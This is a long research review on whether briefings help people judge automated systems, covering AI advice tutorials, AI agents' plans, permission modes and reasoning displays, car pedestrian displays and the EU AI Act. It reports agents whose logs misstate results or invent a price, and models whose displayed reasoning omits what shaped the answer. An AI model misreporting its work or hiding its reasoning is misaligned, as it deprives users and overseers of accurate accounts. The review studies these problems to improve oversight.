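A study by He and colleagues tested whether feedback on people's own ability would help them decide when to follow an AI. The 249 participants answered logic questions alone and then again with advice from an AI. They did six questions, then four, then another six. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six, and participants estimated their own score after each of these sets. For about half of the participants, the middle four questions were a tutorial that showed the correct answers and explained any mistakes.

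On the final six questions, the tutorial had no significant overall effect on accuracy or reliance. He and colleagues argue that this overall result combines opposite effects on people who had underestimated their score on the first six questions and people who had overestimated it. The table shows the tutorial groups' results before and after the tutorial.

| Measure | Underestimated themselves (37 people) | Overestimated themselves (50 people) |
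|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 73% before, 55% after | 46% before, 51% after |
| Switched to the AI's right answer when their own was wrong | 68% before, 45% after | 24% before, 36% after |
| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 72% before, 30% after | 29% before, 52% after |

The tutorial therefore seemed to make the first group worse at both parts of appropriate reliance and the second group better at both. The declines were all significant, but the improvements did not meet the study's strict threshold of *p* < 0.0125.

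Chance could produce much the same pattern. He and colleagues sorted people by comparing their estimates with their scores on only six questions. People who had been lucky on those questions were more likely to count as underestimating their score, and unlucky people as overestimating it. On the next six questions, luck would tend to even out and the two groups' scores would move closer together, with or without a tutorial, an effect called regression to the mean. The table can't rule this out because it compares these people only with their own earlier results, not with similar people who had no tutorial.

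The same problem affects the finding that people estimated their own scores more accurately after the tutorial. Their average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14, but the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, so the average was likely to fall even if the tutorial had no effect.

He et al. also report that changes in self-assessment account for 59% of the improvement in accuracy among people who had overestimated themselves. But they calculate self-assessment by subtracting a person's actual score from their estimated score, so part of this relationship arises because a higher actual score automatically lowers the self-assessment value.

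If the tutorial did harm the people who had underestimated themselves, the choice of examples may be one reason. The AI answered only two of the four tutorial questions correctly, a lower rate than on the other questions. He et al. suggest that these people came to feel superior to the AI. Trainers who show people examples of an AI failing should also tell them how often it fails in normal use.

### When specific information does not help

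The lessons on photographs support this explanation, but highlighting uncertain words also gave people specific information, and on the LSAT questions it seemed to make them warier of good and bad advice alike. The highlighting showed where the model had given a word a low probability, which was not necessarily where its reasoning was wrong. Like a confidence score, specific information helps only if it separates good advice from bad.

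People must also be able to recognise the cases in which the system fails. The card for the road photographs listed the AI's accuracy as 62% for images with one to four traffic lights and 86% for images with none. A user trying to find out whether an image contains a traffic light cannot know which figure applies. The card's figure for images without cars, 83%, is easier to use, because people can often tell whether a photograph contains cars even when it is blurred.

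Live recommendations did not clearly help, even though they avoid this difficulty by not requiring the user to recognise anything. On the exam questions, people who saw the recommendations without the lessons scored about 5 points lower than people who had read only the card, although the difference was not significant after correction (*p* = 0.10). A recommendation about whether to trust the AI can itself be wrong, and people have to decide whether to follow it.

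Users are unlikely to discover a system's weak points just by using it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who never learned the correct answers were as likely to follow a language model that had been wrong in the last four trials as one that had been right. In one experiment, reliance was already 83% on the first trial. Trainers therefore need cases with known answers to find out where a system fails and show users its mistakes.

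## Can people be taught to read an AI agent's displayed plans and reasoning?

It may be possible to teach people this, but a search found no experiments that have tried. In existing studies, people trusted an agent's flawed plans about as often as its sound ones, and readers of a model's reasoning could barely tell which sentences had affected what came next. People who write briefings can accurately describe when an agent has to stop and ask for permission, but they can promise much less about whether the agent will carry out its plan correctly or whether its reasoning shows the real basis for an answer.

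An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or access to files, to carry out a task in several steps. Its users depend on its actions as well as its answers, and some of those actions are hard to undo.

### What agents display

Users of agents in late 2026 may see four kinds of signal:

- **A plan to approve.** In the plan mode of Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, the agent explores the user's files and writes a plan before it edits the source code. The user can approve the plan, change it or ask for more planning. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a similar feature, which the agent can also start on its own when a task looks ambiguous.
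- **Progress messages.** These are short notes between actions, such as "Editing auth.py to add the refresh call", an example from Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers. OpenAI likewise tells users of ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks, that they can follow its progress and change direction along the way.
- **A summary of reasoning.** Many models write out their working before they answer. Anthropic never displays this raw text. A different model writes a summary of it, which newer models leave out unless the developer of an application asks for it.
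- **A request for permission.** In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews the actions instead, so the user sees few requests.

### How these cues differ from a yielding light

The table compares the four cues with a car's yielding light.

| Cue | Vocabulary | Rule that ties it to the action | Independent check | Meaning over time |
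|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding light | Lit or unlit | Engineers can link it to the car's decision to yield | The car's speed | Can stay the same for years |
| Plan | Open-ended | None that guarantees a match | The finished work | New wording every time |
| Progress message | Open-ended | None that guarantees a match | The file or web page | New wording every time |
| Reasoning summary | Open-ended | None | None for the reasoning itself | Varies with the models that reason and summarise |
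| Permission request | Fixed choices about an open-ended action | The program waits for an answer | The command or file in question | Depends on the mode |

Liu and Hirayama could explain their car's display in five points because it had only a few states. Nobody can list every plan an agent might write, so a briefing has to teach users how to judge plans, which is harder than teaching them what a light means.

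Of an agent's cues, the permission request is the most like a car's yielding light. It is better in one respect, because the agent waits for the user's decision before acting, whereas the light shows what the car will do. Agents' cues are also normally meant for the person who set the task, while a pedestrian may see a signal meant for someone else.

However, a missing request, like the unlit light on a car, is informative only to someone who knows how often the signal should appear, and that can change from one version to the next. Before version 2.1.228, Claude Code started in Manual mode by default, so a user who saw no request could assume that the agent had probably not edited anything. By version 2.1.283, auto mode had become the default for interactive terminal sessions on every type of subscription, so users can no longer make that assumption when they see no request.

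The same control can do different things in different contexts. In Claude Code, Shift+Tab normally exits plan mode, but when a plan is waiting for approval, it approves the plan. Companies also withdraw products. According to the help page *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI has withdrawn that agent, which asked users to confirm high-impact actions, and now directs people to ChatGPT Work.

### What a briefing could truthfully promise

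Suppose the manager of a small theatre asks Claude Code to raise the adult ticket price on the theatre's website from £12 to £14. The manager starts in plan mode, then switches to Manual mode.

| Cue | What the manager might see | A briefing could promise | A briefing could not promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Change the price list, then test the booking page. | The agent will not edit the site before you approve the plan. | The plan covers every page that shows the price. |
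| Progress message | Price list updated. Testing the booking page. | You can open the page and check the price yourself. | The update worked. |
| Reasoning summary | The price is in one file, so only that file needs to change. | A second model has shortened the agent's reasoning. | The summary includes everything that affected the decision. |
| Permission request | Run the command that publishes the site? | The command will not run unless you approve it. | The command is safe, or the agent will ask before every action. |

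The promises in the third column are about the software around the model or something the user can do, while those in the fourth depend on what the model writes or does, which can vary from task to task. A developer could measure how often an agent departs from approved plans, but the rate would apply only to that model and kind of work, as would a figure for an AI's confidence.

Even the firm promises have exceptions. Claude Code can edit files before the manager approves the plan in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions. When approving the plan, the manager can choose "Yes, manually approve edits", which keeps the later approval requests, or "Yes, and use auto mode", which removes the routine ones. A briefing should explain that choosing auto mode approves the plan and gives up most of the later chances to stop the agent.

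### Do people notice flawed plans?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how 248 people reviewed an agent's plans for six simulated everyday tasks. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then turned each main step into an action. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct each action as the agent proposed it, do both or do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

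The table covers the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the actions.

| Task | Quality of the plan | Trusted the plan | Agent got the right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

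On average, these people trusted the flawed plans 86% of the time and the sound ones 87% of the time, so their trust almost didn't vary with the quality of the plan.

The last column shows that recognising a flawed plan would not have been enough to predict the result. The agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request for the trip to Japan, even though its plan was sound, and it usually got the credit card task right despite a flawed plan. He and colleagues count trust in a plan as calibrated if it matches the plan's quality, so trusting the Japan plan was right by their measure. Across all the groups, 235 of 717 plans with the top quality rating led to a wrong result.

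The currency task is the closest thing here to a test of a briefing. Its plan put two transactions into one step, although the agent could carry out only one action per step. All participants had completed a tutorial that covered this rule, yet only 11% of the group in the table distrusted the plan. Among people who could edit the plan, its average quality rose only from 2.0 to about 2.3 or 2.4 out of 5. Because everyone took the tutorial, these results don't show how much it helped, but most people clearly did not apply the rule they had been taught.

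Letting people intervene had mixed effects. Editing slightly lowered the average quality of the three sound plans, from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. For the trip to Japan, reviewing each action raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23% among people who could not edit the plan. During the review, they could see the itinerary the agent had chosen. Neither editing nor reviewing made trust better calibrated overall.

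The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, so current agents would probably complete these errands much more reliably. The difficulty of judging a tidy, plausible plan may have changed less.

More recent evidence suggests that people seldom change plans. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, observed 24 people using a plan mode for Excel that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before it wrote a plan, the agent asked questions about what the user wanted. Participants answered 88 of its 99 questions, but only 10 participants changed the first plan, and only two edited its text directly. Fourteen still spoke positively about being able to edit or rearrange the plan.

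These users may have left the plans alone because the plans already reflected their answers. Kumar and colleagues did not plant any errors, so it is hard to tell whether users were satisfied or inattentive. The questions prompted 37% of users' new requirements and the plans only 7%, so people may find it easier to answer a question about one decision than to spot what is missing from a full plan. If so, a designer could sometimes achieve more by asking users about an assumption than by teaching them to find it in the plan.

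### Checking what the agent did

Users can compare a record of completed actions with the result, which should make it easier to verify than a plan, but they often don't make the comparison. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology firm use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

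Participants also asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one, and only three of the six participants noticed.

In a second study, 12 people judged whether an agent's finished answers were correct. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The displays used different tasks, with only two wrong answers each, so some of the gap may come from the tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. This fits the aquarium errors, where looking up ticket prices and multiplying them was a sensible process, but one of the numbers was invented.

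Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a new display that set out requirements and assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Like a briefing, a better display can therefore increase trust without making it more selective.

### Can readers tell what drives the reasoning?

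Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell how a model reached an answer by reading its reasoning. They took reasoning texts from two models working on simple maths problems, removed one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence changed in meaning, the removed sentence had influenced it.

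Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. In each one, they chose which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one, with the altered version as a hint. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. People who took longer, had a scientific background or used AI often did no better. On the 25 questions where at least half of the readers agreed, the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time.

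One question shows why the test is so hard. A problem asks how far James runs if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and readers must pick the earlier sentence in the model's reasoning that led it to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model would have started to plan its method instead. A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that restates the length of the sprints, but removing that sentence changes little, presumably because the model can still read the figure in the problem.

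The experiment is strong evidence that people can't reliably work out which sentences influenced which, but it does not show that the text is useless for finding mistakes. Someone could fail this question and still be able to check the arithmetic. The experiment also covers only the influence of one sentence on another.

Readers scored 38% on texts from DeepSeek-R1 but 21% on texts from Qwen-3, so what people learn about one model's reasoning may not apply to another's. All participants had the same instructions, so we don't know whether practice with feedback would help.

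### Does seeing the reasoning help people judge an answer?

For most users, whether the answer is right matters more than which sentence influenced which. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, assigned 25 people to each of five displays. Participants had finished secondary school and judged AI answers to science and maths problems that most of them could not solve. Half of the answers were wrong. The third column is recalculated from the published figures.

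| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | All judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues found that full reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2, and that it led to as many correct judgments as arguments on both sides. These figures give mixed support to their conclusion that reasoning text persuades people without informing them and that only two-sided arguments improve their judgment. Differences in overall accuracy of this size could easily be due to chance in groups of 25.

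The summary is closest to what Anthropic displays, and it had little effect on either kind of answer. The two-sided arguments were the only display that clearly seemed to lower acceptance of wrong answers, perhaps because they gave readers a specific objection to consider. A briefing could encourage users to ask an AI for arguments against its answer, although someone who can't solve the problem may struggle to judge those arguments too.

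### What the reasoning can leave out

Even a user who understands the displayed reasoning perfectly could draw the wrong conclusion if it omits something that affected the answer. Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues argue that models' displayed reasoning can be unfaithful. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines a related problem, differences between a model's reasoning text and its final answer.

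*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that such omissions also happen with ordinary questions, without misleading hints planted by researchers. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. For example, it might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and also yes when asked whether it is shorter. A user who saw only one of these answers would have no reason to suspect a problem.

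Models that reason at length before they answer give more faithful reasoning, but it is still not completely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews earlier work, describes faithfulness as dependent on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A briefing therefore can't give one general figure for how far to trust displayed reasoning.

Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied in 2025 that reasoning text may be highly informative despite being unfaithful in this sense. The two positions are compatible. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but it is more likely to need written intermediate steps for a long calculation, and a reader can check those steps. Levy and colleagues also note that models are more accurate when they write out their reasoning, so the text does contribute to the answer.

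An honest briefing would therefore explain that finding a mistake in the reasoning is a good reason to check the answer. Finding no mistake is less informative, because the text may omit what mattered and a summary may omit more.

### Briefings that nobody has compared

Most of these studies included a briefing, but none tested its effect. In the study by He and colleagues, everyone received a tutorial, and Kumar and colleagues demonstrated the plan mode to all participants before they used it. In *Graphionale* (2026), an experiment on showing a model's reasoning as graphs or text, all participants had a tutorial on how to interpret the version they would see. The researchers varied the display but not the explanation, so the effect of explaining it remains unknown.

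Researchers also do not yet know how the displays themselves affect the way users check an agent's work. *Plover* (2026), which presents an agent that users steer through its plan, calls this an open question. Visible plans make an agent easier to inspect, but they may lead people to accept its progress too readily when the agent appears confident.

The most promising advice a briefing could give is probably where to look besides the agent's messages. Opening the shopping cart would have been enough for the pizza customer, who did not need to understand the agent's reasoning or know how often its logs were wrong. A pedestrian can similarly watch whether a car is braking. For the aquarium passes, a user could check the child's ticket price on the official website. These checks work however the agent phrases its messages, and they should still work when the model changes. But they take time,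 and a user who had to repeat every step would gain little from having an agent. A useful briefing would therefore have to identify the few results worth checking in each kind of task, such as a price, a date or a recipient.

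## Do briefings reach users and last outside the laboratory?

Car dealers and employers can brief a system's users, but nobody can brief everyone who might walk in front of a driverless car. When researchers drove an apparently driverless car around a British university campus, most of the surveyed pedestrians who had waited to cross had not noticed its display before crossing. There is also little evidence on how long people remember an explanation, because studies that brought people back usually gave them reminders or more practice.

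### How long does an explanation last?

In *A Longitudinal Video Study on Communicating Status and Intent*, Faas, Kao and Baumann (2020) taught pedestrians what several external displays meant and showed them the displays, according to Tran and colleagues' paper on interconnected displays. Seven to nine days later, the researchers tested what participants remembered, corrected any mistakes and showed them the displays again. The displays' benefits for acceptance and user experience persisted, and those for trust and reliance may have grown.

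These results show how people respond to a display when they understand it, but not how many still understand it after a week. If a fifth of those who know what a light means forgot it each week, then without reminders 64% would still know after two weeks and 41% after four. If researchers corrected everyone's mistakes before each session, participants' ratings would show no sign of this forgetting. The share of people who needed correcting would be better evidence of it.

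Recalling the meaning is also practice, so even people who needed no correction had an advantage over someone who sees an explanation once. Outside the laboratory, forgetting probably matters least for signals people see every day and most for rare ones. A driver might go months without seeing a takeover request and then have only a few seconds to remember what it means.

Other studies with several sessions mainly show the effects of continued practice. In *Pedestrians’ Mental Model Development after Initial Encounters with Automated Driving Systems* (2022), 37 people received instruction and then met an automated vehicle 60 times over three days at a test site. Some saw only its status, while others also saw what it had detected and whether it was going to yield. The second group thought the vehicle communicated its intentions better, but participants' mental models did not develop over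 the three days.

The instruction may have lasted, or the encounters may have taught people little new. Either way, the result is a reason not to assume that practice will correct a poor briefing. The paper itself recommends considering pedestrians' misconceptions when designing displays and instructing people.

Experience can also change how people respond to a signal. In *Pedestrians’ Crossing Decisions While Interacting with Automated Vehicles*, 21 people pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. Over three sessions, they came to feel safer crossing close to a yielding car if its display showed its status, perception and intention. This is useful if the car is really yielding, but could leave people closer to the car if the display is wrong.

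Colley, Kornmüller and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Effects of External Communication of Automated Vehicles*, found a similar change in virtual reality. Twenty-four people crossed a street 12 times in all, on three days within a week. Their ratings of how well they understood the vehicles rose from 3.74 to 4.11 out of 5 between the first and third days. They also said the light on the car's bumper influenced their decisions more as the days went by.

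Judging by the published averages, there were slightly fewer collisions with the light (about 14) than without it (about 19). But on the last day, when automated cars shared the road with human-driven ones, there were more collisions with the light. This could be an early sign of over-reliance, though the evidence is weak. Each combination of day, traffic and display had only 24 crossings, so a few careless people could have produced the difference.

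Evidence on drivers is a little more encouraging. Both groups in the simulator study of tutorials still had adequate mental models after three weeks, and quiz scores in the road trial of cruise control and lane keeping held up fairly well for up to a week. Neither study shows what drivers would remember after a year, or whether they would remember it in time to act.

### What passers-by do without a briefing

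In *On face value* (2025), Large, Harvey and colleagues studied people who had received no explanation. The researchers drove a Nissan Leaf around the University of Nottingham with the driver hidden in a costume that looked like a car seat. A second researcher sat in the back, posing as a passenger, and operated the displays. The car always gave way at three zebra crossings and one unmarked crossing point.

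The researchers filmed 520 pedestrians and received 64 survey responses. Of the respondents, 33 believed the car was driving itself and 20 were unsure. Each answered questions about one of three displays. The first was an animated face with the words "I am giving way" in a speech bubble. The second was a picture of a car with the words "giving way". The third was a light that moved along a strip above the windscreen like an eye and blinked when the car gave way.

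| Display | Confident about what it meant | Trusted the message |
|---|---|---|
| Face and words | 15 of 23 | 12 of 23 |
| Car and words | 16 of 23 | 16 of 23 |
| Moving light | 4 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

Fifteen of the 18 people who answered about the moving light found it unclear. An explanation might have helped them, as it did in the Swedish experiments, but they would also have had to notice the light. Of the 43 respondents who had been waiting to cross, 25 (58%) had not realised before crossing that the car had a display. Only 10 (23%) said it had influenced their decision.

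The true share who noticed the display may have been even lower, because the researchers deliberately approached pedestrians who had reacted noticeably to the car, and those people then chose whether to answer the survey. But drivers in Britain have to give way at zebra crossings, so pedestrians had less reason to look for a display than on an ordinary stretch of road.

Inattention limits what a public campaign can achieve. If a campaign taught half the population what a light meant, but only 40% of people noticed the light before crossing, about 20% would see and understand it in time. Teaching people to look for the light could raise that share, but it might draw their attention away from the car's movement. In Nottingham, pedestrians looked longest at the car when it displayed the face. They took 8.5 seconds to cross in that condition, compared with 7.6 seconds when the car had no display.

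People managed without understanding the displays because they could use what they already knew about traffic. Almost all of those filmed crossed in front of the car, and most kept a steady pace. When asked what information mattered most in their decision, respondents mostly named the car's speed, distance or position. More than a tenth of the pedestrians gestured to the car, usually to thank it or its driver. Some may have thought a person was driving, but the habit seems to persist even when no driver is visible.

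A study of Pony AI robotaxis offers less evidence about pedestrians who have had no instruction. In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues told 33 participants that the car was fully self-driving and asked them to cross a public road as often as they could in 20 minutes. A light on the roof showed that the car was in automated mode. The study measured participants' trust in automated cars, but not whether they had understood or used the light.

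Chang and colleagues report that trust rose, particularly among people who felt comfortable interacting with automated cars. The main table gives a *p*-value of 0.2 for the change over time, but the statistical model lets that change depend on people's comfort score, so the *p*-value applies to someone with a score of zero, on a scale that starts at 1. It is therefore little evidence about the average change and does not contradict the reported rise. The bigger limitation is that the cars always responded safely, which gave participants good reason to trust them more but no chance to learn when they should not.

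### Dealers, adverts and schools

The buyer of an automated car is the easiest person to brief, because a dealer can demonstrate the icons, answer questions and let the buyer practise. But the dealer will not meet a relative who borrows the car, a tourist who rents one or someone who buys it second-hand. Those drivers may have only the manual and what they infer from the system's name. A short in-car tutorial could reach all of them if it starts for each new driver rather than only once for each car.

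Passers-by are not buying the car, so they cannot be briefed at the point of sale. Liu and Hirayama propose using television commercials to explain external displays to the public. A commercial could show a car slowing down as its light comes on, which is much easier to follow than a written description. It would also reach many people who never intend to buy such a car.

The briefing that Liu and Hirayama tested was much more thorough than a commercial. Their participants, who were in a car park, could ask questions and met the same car within minutes. Someone might see a commercial while cooking dinner and not meet the car for six months, and nobody would check whether they had understood it. Some pedestrians, including young children and foreign visitors, would probably never see the commercial.

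Carmakers also have a reason to make their products look good. Accurate training that emphasised a system's capabilities made drivers overconfident, and a commercial with the same emphasis could have the same effect on pedestrians. The message "The light means that the car has seen you" would be appealing but dangerous. A road-safety agency would be better suited to write the script, because it could include the less appealing advice to wait until the car has slowed down.

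Holländer's doctoral thesis recommends training people in driving schools or public schools. Teachers can check what pupils have understood, and lessons about lights would fit with existing lessons on crossing the road. However, the training would spread slowly and reach older pedestrians last. If schools taught one year group each year, about an eighth of the population would have had the lesson after ten years, assuming people live for about 80 years and year groups are similar in size.

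### Standard signals

Standardisation could reduce how much people have to learn. If every manufacturer used the same light for the same purpose, a pedestrian could learn its meaning once and apply it to every car. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 620 publications on external displays and found that standardisation is particularly urgent for lights, because their meaning is abstract and people have to learn it in advance.

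So far, standards bodies have concentrated on marker lamps, which show that an automated system is driving. SAE International's recommended practice for these lamps, J3134, is guidance rather than law, so each country's lighting rules determine whether a carmaker may fit them.

| Country or body | Position described in the 2026 review |
|---|---|
| China | A draft national standard proposes specifications for marker lamps. |
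| Singapore | Trial rules allow the authorities to require external signals. |
| United States | General lighting rules restrict the colour, position, brightness and activation of lamps. |
| United Nations vehicle rules | Symbols that a vehicle projects onto the road must be white. |

The review also notes that Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise marker lamps. The US draft rule from October 2026 would allow marker lamps on self-driving vehicles in general. The lamps would be optional, so a car without one might still be driving itself.

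There is no comparable agreement on signals of intent. According to Tran and colleagues' review, researchers increasingly agree on simple visual cues that clarify what a car intends to do, but national rules for automated vehicles mainly cover signals that show who or what is driving. The yielding lights in most of the pedestrian experiments therefore have no common legal form that a school or road-safety agency could teach. Some designs would conflict with existing rules. The UN requires white symbols, but the cars in the Sydney experiment projected green and red crossings.

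Regulators have good reasons to be cautious about lights that signal a car's intent. A marker lamp is wrong only if it misreports which system is driving, whereas a yielding light can mislead someone into the path of a moving car. A standard yielding light would make both its correct meaning and this mistake easier to teach to a whole population. But leaving intent out of the standards does not prevent confusion. Pedestrians may still take a marker lamp to mean that the car has detected them, so even the simplest standard lamp needs a short briefing on what it does not mean.

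### What EU law requires for AI systems

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some kinds of briefing about AI systems a legal duty. Most of these duties fall on companies that provide AI systems and on organisations that use them at work, which the Act calls deployers.

| Article | Applies to | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Take measures to give staff, as far as possible, a sufficient level of AI literacy |
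| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Supply instructions that cover accuracy, limitations, foreseeable risks and how to interpret the output |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it |

High-risk systems include many of those used for hiring, credit scoring and grading exams. Articles 13 and 14 do not generally cover someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe. They also do not require anyone to explain a car's lights to pedestrians, because vehicles covered by EU vehicle-approval rules are mostly exempt from both articles.

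Article 13 requires the provider of a hiring system to supply information about how accurate it is and when it may fail, which is much more than the pedestrian briefings contained. The deployer receives these instructions and could use them to write a good briefing, but a recruiter who sees only a score beside each applicant's name may never read them. Article 26 helps to address this by separately requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

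Article 14 also says that overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest goal, since explaining the bias to Skitka's participants reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. An employer who wanted overseers to avoid both kinds of error would need to test them on cases where the system is wrong. The Act does not require such a test, and Article 4 largely lets each organisation decide the content and format of its literacy training.

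Article 4 took effect on 2 February 2025. Under the 2024 text, Articles 13 and 14 were to apply to the high-risk uses mentioned above from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. It also proposed replacing the Article 4 duty with a duty on the Commission and national governments to encourage literacy training. Until Article 13 applies to a system, a deployer that wants the system's error rates should ask for them in the contract.

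### When an update makes a briefing false

A briefing can become wrong when the display changes, even if users still remember what they were told. Tran and colleagues describe how Waymo changed its use of the roof display on its robotaxis. In 2020, the display showed identifiers that helped passengers find their car. By 2023, it could also show symbols about pedestrians crossing and warn cyclists that a door was about to open. A cyclist who had learned in 2020 that the display was only for passengers would have had good reason to ignore that warning.

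Software used at work can change faster. For example, Claude Code's new default mode changed what it means when no permission request appears. If an employer trains staff every January, and one update at a random time of year changes what a signal means, staff will rely on an outdated briefing for an average of six months.

Article 13 partly addresses this. It requires instructions to describe changes that the provider planned when it first assessed the system, and to cover maintenance, including software updates, but it cannot ensure that users read the new version. A provider could reach more users by explaining the change on the screen the first time the signal appears with its new meaning, or by using a new symbol for the new meaning so that what users learned about the old symbol stays true.

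Carmakers cannot show pedestrians such a notice. If a carmaker changes the meaning of an external light overnight, pedestrians will keep relying on the meaning they learned before. Once the public has learned a signal, it is safer to keep its meaning and use a visibly different signal for anything new.

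## What do the existing studies fail to test?

None of the main briefing experiments shows whether explaining a signal helps people when the signal is wrong. Some never showed participants a wrong signal, others had no unbriefed comparison group, and almost none compared participants' predictions with what happened. Most of these gaps would be fairly easy to fill for AI displays, because a wrong answer in a laboratory would not harm anyone.

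### Twenty experiments compared

The table counts warnings, tutorials and practice as briefings. "Wrong signals" includes wrong advice from an AI. "Predictions scored" means that people said what the system would do, or whether it was right, and the researchers checked their answers.

| Experiment | Randomised unbriefed group | Wrong signals | Predictions scored | Behaviour as well as ratings | Delayed test |
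|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Hirayama, windscreen message | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Habibovic and colleagues, windscreen lights | No | No | No | No | No |
| Tran and colleagues, linked displays | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Kaleefathullah and colleagues, light band | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Holländer and colleagues, symbols on a car | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Hensch and colleagues, car-park lights | No | Yes | No | No | No |
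| Mueller and colleagues, dashboard icons | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Zhang, Guo and colleagues, road drive | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang, Kim and Brennan, driving simulator | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| *First encounters with the automated vehicle* | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bahner and colleagues, life-support alarm | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Skitka, flying task | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
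| Chen and colleagues, phishing warnings | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Li, Yang and colleagues, AI confidence | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Li and Steyvers, AI confidence | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bo and colleagues, AI disclaimer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mozannar and colleagues, lessons on AI errors | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, self-assessment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
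| Qazi and colleagues, trained doctors | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Only five experiments have a full unbriefed group. Four of these also include wrong signals and measure behaviour, but their briefings covered a system's reliability, its use or people's own accuracy, rather than what a displayed signal means. Mueller and colleagues explained what signals mean, but their icons were always right. No experiment has tested the most important combination, which is to randomly assign people to learn or not learn a signal's meaning and then show them a false signal.

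Only Li and Steyvers tested whether people could predict what the system would do, and they taught people through feedback instead of an explanation. Other researchers used quizzes or ratings of how predictable the system felt, which cannot show whether people have a better mental model.

Two experiments tested people after a delay, one within a week and the other after three weeks, without first checking what they remembered. Everyone in both experiments had received some instruction, so the results can't separate what people remembered from what they would have worked out anyway. Tran and colleagues briefed people three days in advance but had them explain the material back before they crossed.

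Their experiment also tested how people respond to an overcautious display, but not to one that falsely indicates safety. In some trials, the red crossing stayed on even when the gaps in traffic were long enough to cross, as it might if the cars had a weak connection.

The behaviour column has 16 entries, the most of any column. Experiments with no entry there cannot measure over-reliance, however thoroughly they measure trust. No experiment has tested a briefing on AI agents' plans, so the table has no row for them.

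### Higher trust is not always better

Many studies treat a rise in trust as a benefit. *eHMI for All* (2026) tested external displays with people acting as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers in virtual reality. Average trust was 3.72 with the displays and 2.97 without them. Whether the higher trust is an improvement depends on how often the displays are right. A display that was wrong half the time might raise trust just as much among people who had not yet noticed the errors.

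In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice. They conclude that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately either. One reason is that someone may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them.

Measuring behaviour solves this problem only if researchers separate right advice from wrong advice. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow the AI. Suppose an AI is right in 70 of 100 cases. Someone who follows it in exactly those 70 cases has the same agreement rate as someone who follows it in 70 cases picked at random and so accepts about 21 wrong answers.

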